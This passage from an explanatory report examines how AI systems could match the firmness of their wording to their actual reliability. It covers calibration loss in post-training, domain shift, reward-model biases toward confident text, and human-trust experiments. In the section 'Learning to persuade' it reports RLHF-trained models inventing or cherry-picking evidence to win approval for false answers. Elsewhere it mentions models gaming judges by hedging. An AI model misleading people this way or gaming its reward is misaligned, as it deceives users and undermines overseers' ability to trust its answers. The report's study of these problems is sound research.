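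*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) found one way such training can fail. One model trained with a machine listener sometimes gave bare coordinates instead of a description, which the machine could use to find the object but which are of little use to a person looking at a picture. This happened in only 0.78% of its references, and in at most 0.03% for the other trained models, and it was easy to spot. A phrase that makes a simulated listener trust an answer but means little to people would be much harder to notice. So would a phrase that persuades both the simulated listener and people regardless of whether the answer is right.

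## When the internal confidence is wrong

Whether a system sets style by a rule, a prompt or training, it relies on the model's own signs of confidence when it answers. If these are wrong, the style will be wrong too, and a reader who knows nothing about the subject can't tell.

### The limit set by the estimate

Suppose a system writes firmly when the confidence score C is above a threshold θ, and tentatively otherwise. Let a(c) be the share of right answers among those with score c. The share of firm answers that are right is then

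$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{firm})=\mathbb{E}\,[\,a(C)\mid C>\theta\,]$$

If a system writes firmly whenever its confidence score is above a threshold, the accuracy of its firm answers is the average accuracy of answers above that threshold, however it words them. With a threshold of 0.9, if answers above it are right only 55% of the time, firm answers will also be right 55% of the time, even if every reader recognises the firm style.

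The same limit applies to more than two styles:

$$I(\text{correctness};\text{human confidence})\le I(\text{correctness};\text{style})\le I(\text{correctness};C)$$

Here I denotes mutual information, and the rule is called the data processing inequality. The first step assumes the reader judges by style alone, and the second assumes the system chooses the style from the score alone.

### A familiar domain and a new one

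Suppose readers give every answer a confidence of 0.8 when the style is uniform, but give firm answers 0.95 and tentative ones 0.5 when the styles are matched. Suppose also that the developers tuned the system on a familiar domain, and people then start using it in a new one.

| | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers the system rates as firm | 50% | 90% |
| Firm answers that are right | 95% | 55% |
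| Tentative answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Average error with matched styles | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average error with a uniform style | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| Readers' AUC with matched styles | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The average error is the distance between human confidence and the success rate of the group, firm or tentative, to which the system assigns the answer. In the familiar domain, matched styles give no error, and the uniform style gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.225. In the new domain, the matched styles give 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36, and the uniform style gives 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.255. (The ECE would be only 0.075 for the uniform style in the familiar domain, because it puts all the answers in one bin and the errors partly cancel.)

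Matching therefore does more harm than good in the new domain. With matching, 40.5% of all answers there are firm but wrong, compared with 2.5% in the familiar domain.

Whether matching helps overall depends on how often people ask about the new domain. By average error, matching is better than a uniform style until about 68% of questions come from that domain. By the Brier score, which penalises large errors more heavily, it is better only until about 42%. Someone who asks only about the new domain is worse off with matching, even if the average over all questions improves.

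### Confident errors despite apparent knowledge

Models sometimes give a wrong answer with high internal confidence even though they can answer the question correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then put these questions into slightly different prompts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students prepare for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

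The models now got some of the questions wrong. For each measure of certainty, such as the probability of the first token or semantic entropy, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers scored above that threshold. If a model gave 1879 in all six plain attempts but told the schoolchild 1877 with a probability of 0.9, a system that matched style to this probability would state the wrong year firmly.

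On TriviaQA, the instruction-tuned Mistral's confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of its errors, so the confident errors were not just noise. The larger Gemma model was as certain of its errors as the smaller one, or slightly more so.

The 10% to 40% range covers only errors on questions that the models had answered correctly before, and the prompts were chosen to cause mistakes, so the range doesn't show how common confident errors are in ordinary use. The study also leaves out cases where a model has learned something false. Answers in those cases would get a firm style too.

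Generating more answers to the same prompt was the least effective way to catch these errors. The researchers did not test asking the question again without the surrounding story, but this might work better, because they had selected questions that the models answered correctly in plain form.

### Unfamiliar subjects

A confidence estimate can work well in one part of a field and fail in another. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 medical questions. It measured confidence as the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices.

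| Questions | Accuracy | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam | 72.2% | 0.781 |
| Health and biology | 80.8% | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 0.506 |

The paper describes these figures as calibration, but AUC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the specialist questions, the model's confidence contained almost no information about whether its answers were right, so no choice of style could have helped a reader who lacked medical knowledge.

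Low accuracy explains part of this. The specialist questions had ten options, and a model that could reliably answer about 5% of them and picked at random on the rest would also get 14.8% right. Nearly two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses, and no estimator can distinguish these from wrong guesses. Even an estimator that perfectly separated the reliable answers from the guesses would reach an AUC of only about 0.68.

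Other estimators did no better on 200 of the specialist questions. Agreement among five samples had an AUC of 0.52, and the model's self-reported confidence had an AUC of 0.39. An AUC below 0.5 means confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers, but with only about 30 right answers this could be chance.

The results for five newer and much larger models are more informative, because these models got between 31% and 58% of the specialist questions right. The researchers used self-reported confidence, and tested each model on 200 questions from each set:

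| Model | AUC, licensing exam | AUC, specialist medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The paper presents this as the same failure in all five models, but only the first three had a useful estimate to begin with. The licensing-exam figures are also uncertain, because most of the models got only 8 to 18 of those questions wrong. Still, a developer who tested Qwen3.7-Plus on the exam alone would greatly overestimate how informative its confidence is on specialist questions.

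The kind of question can matter as much as the subject. In tests by Goloburda and colleagues, semantic density scored highest of 16 estimators on questions with a single right answer, at 0.64. When the researchers added ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers, its score fell to 0.38, and nine of the other estimators beat it. An estimator chosen only for its score on single-answer questions may therefore be the wrong one for real use.

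Training a probe on hidden states doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that carried over between datasets requiring similar reasoning but gave inconsistent gains between different kinds of task, such as factual recall and mathematics.

### Calibration lost in post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning and preference training, and often reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Post-training can make calibration worse, and the best-known early source for this finding is OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023).

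The same happens in more recent open-weight models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. These are the averages, with ECE calculated from the probabilities of all four options:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 |
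| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

The damage varied greatly between models. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model. A threshold that works for one model may therefore be useless for another.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why base models start out well calibrated. A base model learns by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual text. Suppose it chooses between two possible answers and gives its favourite 0.7 on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is

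$$-0.6\log 0.7-0.4\log 0.3\approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered the probability to 0.6, the loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training removes such easily corrected errors, provided the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Post-training has other goals, so it doesn't keep confidence in line with accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning can also cause a mismatch between the two, because the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

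The researchers tested this on models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated.

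Reasoning models also tend to be overconfident. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that nine models, six of them reasoning models, assigned to their chosen option after reasoning. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence and overconfidence both increase during reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

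One cause may be that developers rarely measure calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. Reward models that give confident answers higher scores may also contribute.

Some of the repairs researchers have proposed have drawbacks. Ozaki and colleagues told models to avoid five phrases that went with high confidence in their reasoning. This cut ECE from 0.245 to 0.079 for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but the model's accuracy fell from 62% to 25%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the method as causing no drop in performance.

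Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence with P(true), which involves asking the model whether an answer is true. A style-matching system could easily present its draft as the user's when requesting a confidence estimate. In the study, presenting answers this way lowered ECE by 0.10 on average. But the researchers asked about all four options in each question, three of which were wrong, so much of this improvement could have come from a general drop in confidence. They did not report whether the method helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

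*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a more complete fix. After reinforcement learning, further training Qwen3-4B to imitate correct answers gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUC of 0.879. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the tests, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

### What confident errors do to readers

When a model is overconfident, readers can become more overconfident. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. Participants answered and estimated the probability that they were right. Some then saw only the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others also saw the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. All could revise their answer and confidence.

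Before seeing any model's answer, people overestimated their accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Seeing a model's answer made them 5.6 to 7 points more accurate, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence made people surer without making them significantly more accurate.

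The effect was largest for people who had been less sure of themselves. Their overconfidence rose by 7.0 points when they saw the answer alone and by 14.1 points when they also saw the stated confidence. They are probably the most similar to people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know.

The experiment used explicit numbers and measured people's confidence in their own final answers, so it does not show how they would react to a firm style. But it suggests that communicating confidence more clearly can do harm when that confidence is too high.

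Readers who discover confident errors may react in the opposite way. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

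In the control group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout. Another group saw ten answers of this kind, then five wrong answers with high confidence, then 45 more normal ones. The control group bet about 7 cents on average and judged correctly 89% of the time, while the group that saw the errors bet about 5 cents and judged correctly 78% of the time. Five right answers with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

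A second test varied the number of confident errors. After nine of them, people judged 72% of the answers correctly up to the 40th question and 84% from then on, a partial recovery. Their bets barely rose, from 5.6 cents before the 40th question to 5.8 afterwards, when the control group bet 6.8. A single error had no significant effect.

Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people bet less on both kinds of question afterwards, although the drop was larger for the kind that had the errors. Confident errors in a new domain could therefore make people ignore the firm style in a familiar domain where it is reliable.

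These results again concern explicit numbers. The participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right, and they saw the confident errors in a row. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so they may keep trusting confident errors like those in the example's new domain. Tone and length express confidence less definitely than a percentage does, and it is unclear how quickly people would stop trusting them.

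### Recalibrating for each domain

Recalibration adjusts confidence scores using answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. It works best when the scores are too high but still rank answers well. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o and o1. When the models' stated confidence was 100%, they were right 80% to 86% of the time, and for each 10-point drop in confidence, accuracy fell by about 25 points. A stated confidence of 90% would therefore correspond to accuracy of roughly 55% to 60%. A system could learn this relationship and reserve the firm style for the highest scores.

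In the worked example, recalibration would show that firm answers in the new domain are right only 55% of the time. The system would then write all its answers there tentatively, and readers would give each a confidence of 0.5. The average error would fall from 0.36 to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, but the AUC would be 0.5 because all the answers would sound alike.

Researchers found that correcting confidence scores can't make them distinguish right answers from wrong ones if the original scores contain no information about which are right. Their methods included reversing the order of the scores and weighting them by how closely each question resembled a licensing exam. The best AUC on specialist questions was 0.507, compared with 0.506 before correction.

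A correction fitted to one domain can also fail in another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its method reduced expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the questions changed. But a variant that worked well on its original data did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another.

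Some calibration methods seem to transfer better. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a separate calibrator that learned from mathematical reasoning and stayed well calibrated on factual questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), models trained for calibration on one set of trivia questions had an ECE of 0.067 on another, compared with 0.085 after ordinary preference training. Two sets of trivia are quite similar, so this is a fairly easy test.

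The safest approach is to grade some answers from the new domain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) concludes that thresholds with a guaranteed error rate need such examples. But when the system moved from one set of open questions to another, it could not certify any answers, even when it set its threshold using only examples from the new set. This suggests that the confidence scores were too weak to support the guarantee, as well as poorly suited to transfer.

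A rough check needs few examples. Out of 20 firm answers, about 19 would be right in the example's familiar domain, but only about 11 in the new one. Estimating the success rate to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 answers. The developers should also repeat the check after changing the model, since post-training can change the scores.

### Neutral styles and stricter thresholds

When no marked answers are available, a system can use a neutral style for unfamiliar subjects. It must first recognise those subjects, which may be easier than judging each answer. She and colleagues trained a classifier that could distinguish the specialist questions from the licensing exam, although it couldn't predict which answers would be right. They recommend that medical systems look up sources by default when nobody has tested the system's confidence scores on the subject, and treat an AUC below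 0.55 as a warning. Their advice is about retrieval, but a neutral style is a similar precaution.

The neutral style should sound fairly modest. In the new domain, a style that readers interpret as 0.8 gives an average error of 0.255, while one they interpret as 0.6 would give 0.055. A very tentative style would mislead readers if the model turned out to be good at the subject. Readers may also take a neutral style to mean medium confidence, when it means that nobody has checked.

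Another option is to raise the threshold for the firm style in every domain. Suppose this makes half of each domain's firm answers tentative, and both halves are right as often as before. The table compares the average error of each approach.

| Approach | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform style, read as 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| Matched styles, original threshold | 0 | 0.36 |
| Matched styles, stricter threshold | 0.11 | 0.20 |
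| Matched in the familiar domain, neutral style read as 0.6 in the new one | 0 | 0.055 |
| Recalibrated for each domain | 0 | 0.045 |

The stricter threshold helps in the new domain only because fewer answers sound firm. The answers that still sound firm are right no more often than before. In the familiar domain, the threshold makes many reliable answers sound doubtful, though this would do less harm if the answers made doubtful were the less reliable ones.

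Raising the threshold also does little to catch errors made with very high confidence. In one of Simhi and colleagues' tests, about 20% of the instruction-tuned Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.9 they would still have sounded confident. A higher threshold would have caught more errors but made more right answers sound doubtful. Where probabilities cluster near 1, as Zhang and colleagues found in larger instruction-tuned models, even a large increase in the threshold may change the style of very few answers.

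## The conflict with training on human preferences

Preference training can undo style matching even when the confidence estimate is good. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, and people tend to like long, firm ones. If raters favour that style whether or not an answer is right, the model learns to use it everywhere. Readers then can't use style to judge which answers to doubt.

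### How raters' choices become a reward

Preference training usually has two stages. In the first, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A reward model then learns to give each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y), so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

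Suppose two answers give the same year for the Tay Bridge disaster, one firmly and one tentatively, and raters choose the firm one 60% of the time. Its score will be about 0.4 higher, because σ(0.4) is 0.60. This difference depends only on how often raters chose the firm answer, not on whether they had any reason to think it more reliable.

In the second stage, the model learns to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

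$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the original model, and a smaller β allows a larger change. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a firm answer by e⁴, or about 55. Suppose the original model matched its style to its confidence fairly well, writing 90% of its well-founded answers firmly but only 30% of its doubtful ones. Training would raise these shares to 99.8% and 96%. A 60–40 preference among raters would therefore cut the difference between the two groups from 60 percentage points to about 4.

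This example assumes that raters give the same bonus for firmness on doubtful answers as on well-founded ones. Raters who noticed errors would mark down firm answers that were wrong, so the outcome depends on how many errors raters notice.

### What raters notice

Raters miss more errors in text that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One instruction asked for cautious, uncertain writing, another asked for authoritative, persuasive writing, and two more varied the complexity of the language. Separate groups of people rated the quality of 1,500 outputs, marked their errors, and scored their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

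The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for the assertive outputs. The raters reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, and the cautious outputs got the lowest quality ratings. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Raters may also have disliked other effects of the cautious instruction. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, though the researchers excluded refusals from these results. The instructions changed the whole style of writing, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of implicit cues from those of explicit hedges.

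Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model fitted to such scores would learn to rate a wrong answer above a refusal.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) traces overconfident wording to training on human feedback. It examines base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and preference data, and concludes that raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

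A model can benefit from this bias just by leaving out hedges. In one experiment, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI's replies to difficult questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each reply or look up the answer. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that claimed certainty. When a reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

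### When a firm tone pays

Suppose a firm tone earns 0.4 more reward than a tentative one, and a firm error that raters detect costs 1.0. If the answer has a chance p of being right and raters detect a share d of errors, the average gain from a firm tone is

$$0.4-1.0\,(1-p)\,d$$

For an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right, this is 0.4 − 0.7d. The firm tone therefore pays unless raters catch more than 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, of the errors. The break-even point rises with the chance of being right:

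| Chance that the answer is right | Share of errors raters must catch before a firm tone stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 100% |

With the same numbers, the style a model would learn depends on how many errors raters catch. If they caught 80%, a firm tone would increase the expected reward only when the answer had more than a 0.5 chance of being right, so preference training alone would teach the model to match its tone to its confidence. If they caught less than 40%, a firm tone would increase the expected reward even for answers that were certain to be wrong, and the model would learn to use it for everything.

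The rewards here are invented, but detection rates around 40% are realistic, since Park and colleagues' participants noticed a missing step about that often. They noticed it less often when the tone was confident, so a confident tone earns the bonus and also reduces the risk of losing it.

### Length and hedges in reward models

Early reward models strongly favored longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences about dialogue (RLCD). On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. Only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT came from improvements within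 bands, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, the model trained with this formula won 56% of comparisons against the model before preference training, while the one trained with the normal reward model won 58%. The judges were language models, which may be biased toward longer answers. However, training with the formula changed more than length. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text on WebGPT than the formula did, but won only 48% of comparisons.

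Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, comparing a wrong solution with a right one that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the right solution to the wrong one 50% of the time when the right one was concise and 84% when it was padded. Padding lowered this share in the four newer models, with the largest drop, from 81% to 56%, in a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

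Reward models are still biased against hedging. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right answers, the models ranked them above wrong answers less often, with an average drop of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9 points for the DeBERTa model and 23 to 31 points for the newer ones.

For style matching, it matters whether this penalty depends on the reward model's knowledge. The researchers split the questions by whether the reward model could pick out the right answer when no answer was hedged. For each group, the table shows how often the model preferred a direct right answer to the same answer with a hedge, averaged over four sets of questions. The last two columns show the results after a correction described below.

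| Reward model | Could pick right answer | Could not | Could, corrected | Could not, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 98% | 94% | 65% | 39% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 97% | 92% | 68% | 48% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 99% | 91% | 63% | 39% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 95% | 74% | 72% | 33% |
| DeBERTa | 70% | 54% | 59% | 40% |

Before the correction, the three Skywork reward models nearly always preferred the direct answer, even on questions where they could not recognise the right one. Training a chatbot with one of these models would rarely reward hedging.

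Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numbers. They attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3) to copies of the same answer. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, both for answers that raters had chosen and for those they had rejected. This test and the one with hedges used explicit statements, while the tests of padding used an implicit cue but did not take the model's confidence into account.

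A reward model can also learn to prefer hedged answers. In a control experiment in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred answers in the training data were longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. Training on this data raised the correlation between the reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging from 0.07 to 0.26. That would make answers sound less certain, but a general preference for hedging is no more informative to readers than one for firmness.

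### Learning to persuade

A model rewarded for people's approval may also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training models on human approval and having people with limited time check their answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After training, people were more likely to approve the answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

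On the reading questions, the trained model sometimes invented or cherry-picked evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. These changes affect how the model explains its answers, so removing hedges or holding length constant would not prevent them. Such training lowers d in the earlier formula, the share of errors that raters catch, so a firm tone raises the expected rating on even more answers.

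LACIE also rewards acceptance by a listener, but it ranks acceptance of a wrong answer last. Developers can apply this ranking only where they can check the answer. When a question has no agreed answer, or nobody has checked the claims, a misleading explanation that the listener accepts earns the same reward as a clear one.

### What length control costs

The most obvious response is to stop rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues tried penalising long outputs, leaving them out of training, rescaling the rewards, and keeping the model closer to its original version. Training failed in some of these attempts. Where it worked, the resulting models won between 41% and 49% of comparisons with the standard model, where 50% would mean they did equally well.

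Changing the preference data had a drawback too. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what the model had learned about human preferences seems to have been that raters prefer longer answers.

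A length penalty can also make a model more overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with three levels of penalty, four times each. These are the averages without a penalty and with the strongest one:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
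| ECE | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that accuracy and the length of answers would have seen no problem. The researchers expect this kind of shift because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models give higher scores to text that sounds confident. Training without the penalty did not change calibration, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage. The result comes from one small model, and the accuracy figure of 0.41 is uncertain (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52). The confidence scores were explicit numbers, so we don't know whether the tone of the answers also changed.

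Even a perfect correction for length would only remove the effect of length on the reward. Training a model to match its style to its confidence requires a reward that is higher for a long, firm answer than for a short, tentative one when the model is probably right, and lower when it is probably wrong.

### Removing the bias against hedging

The correction in the table of reward models comes closer to this. Fein and colleagues found a direction p for hedging in the reward model's hidden states, much as Ji and colleagues did for steering. But instead of adding it to each hidden state h, they removed it:

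$$h_{\mathrm{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

If p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (1, 2), then p·h is 2.2 and the new hidden state is (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along p.

After the correction, the reward models still mostly preferred direct answers on questions they could handle, but usually preferred hedged answers on those they could not. For Skywork Llama 8B, the difference between the two groups of questions grew from 4 points to 26. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%, so the correction seems to do little harm to overall quality.

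The researchers did not train a chatbot with the corrected rewards for hedging. Those rewards also depend on the reward model's knowledge, which may differ from the chatbot's. A chatbot with high confidence in a fact would learn to sound doubtful about it if the reward model lacked that knowledge.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Leng and colleagues instead change what the reward model learns about confidence. In one method, they give one copy of each answer a high confidence score and another copy a low one. They then train the reward model to prefer the high score on answers that raters chose and the low score on those they rejected. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions, this reduced the ECE of a Llama 3 8B model by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with standard training. The researchers also report that the model kept its abilities in general conversation.

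The same method could be applied to implicit cues by writing each answer in a firm style and a tentative one, both without hedges, instead of attaching numbers. But the method assumes that the answer raters chose deserves confidence. If they chose it for its confident tone, the reward model would learn to give more confidence to answers that already sounded confident.

Leng and colleagues also propose adjusting the reward during training:

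$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of such rewards, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the reward if the answer scores 0.5 above average and subtracts 0.4 if it scores 0.5 below.

This penalises confidence in poor answers, but it does not reward the right level of confidence. The adjustment is linear in s, so a model gains most by stating 1 when it expects an above-average answer and 0 when it expects a below-average one, even if it is only 70% sure.

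A strictly proper scoring rule avoids this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward a reasoning model for being right and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence q:

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q equals p, and it also rises with p, so the model cannot gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer and admitting that it is wrong. At p = 0.7, an honest 0.7 earns 0.49 and a claim of 0.95 earns 0.43. Damani and colleagues report much better calibration without a loss of accuracy.

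This reward applies to confidence stated as a number and needs answers that a program can check. To adapt it to style, one would replace q with the confidence a reader infers from the text, much as Band and colleagues did with their simulated reader. The quality of the reward would then be limited by how well the simulated reader responds to tone and length.

### Grading that does not punish doubt

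Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a few extra tests of calibration will not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose telling the model the penalty for errors in advance. With a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is

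$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is above t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 0.3 chance of being right would earn 0.3 on average under ordinary grading, but it loses 1.8 here.

This rule only governs when a model answers, but a grader could adapt it to style by applying the penalty only to answers that sound firm and giving tentative answers a smaller reward and penalty. That would give the model another way to exploit the grading. In image captioning, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) discounts the reward for captions with too many uncertain phrases, because a model could game the judge by hedging systematically. Each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to about 61% of its original value.

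### The cost in user ratings

Style matching may lower ratings less than the bias of reward models suggests. Suppose a system writes 30% of its answers tentatively and the rest firmly, and raters compare it with a system that writes everything firmly. Suppose also that the raters notice no errors, and that the tentative answers win 40% of their comparisons and the firm ones win 50%. The first system then wins 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.50, or 47%, overall.

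Suppose instead that the tentative answers have a 0.3 chance of being right, and raters catch 80% of the firm system's errors. With the penalty from the earlier example, a tentative answer wins 65% of the time against an error the rater catches and 40% of the time otherwise. The matched system would then win about 51% of all comparisons. Developers could help raters catch more errors by giving them more time, or by showing them the correct answer before they choose.

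Researchers don't yet know whether users come to prefer matched answers after learning about errors. The students in the MetaFaith study preferred the better-matched answers, but their task was to judge how well the answers conveyed confidence. Ordinary users might care more about getting a clear reply.

Zhou and colleagues studied what happens when people do learn about an AI's errors. Participants answered 50 questions with an AI's help and got feedback after each one. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look up the answer instead. In one version, the AI sounded certain in five wrong answers among the first 20. Participants in this version scored lower than those whose AI sounded certain only when it was right, and their scores stayed lower in the later rounds, when its wording was reliable again.

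This, like the fall in bets in the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, shows that misplaced firmness can harm users. Neither study asked participants which system they would rather use. Each participant saw only one kind of AI, so those who saw confident errors couldn't compare it with a better-matched system. In a direct test, people would use both kinds for several weeks, learn which answers were wrong, and then choose between them.

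Developers' published guidelines already favour matching style to confidence over uniform firmness. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also warns against unnecessary caveats.

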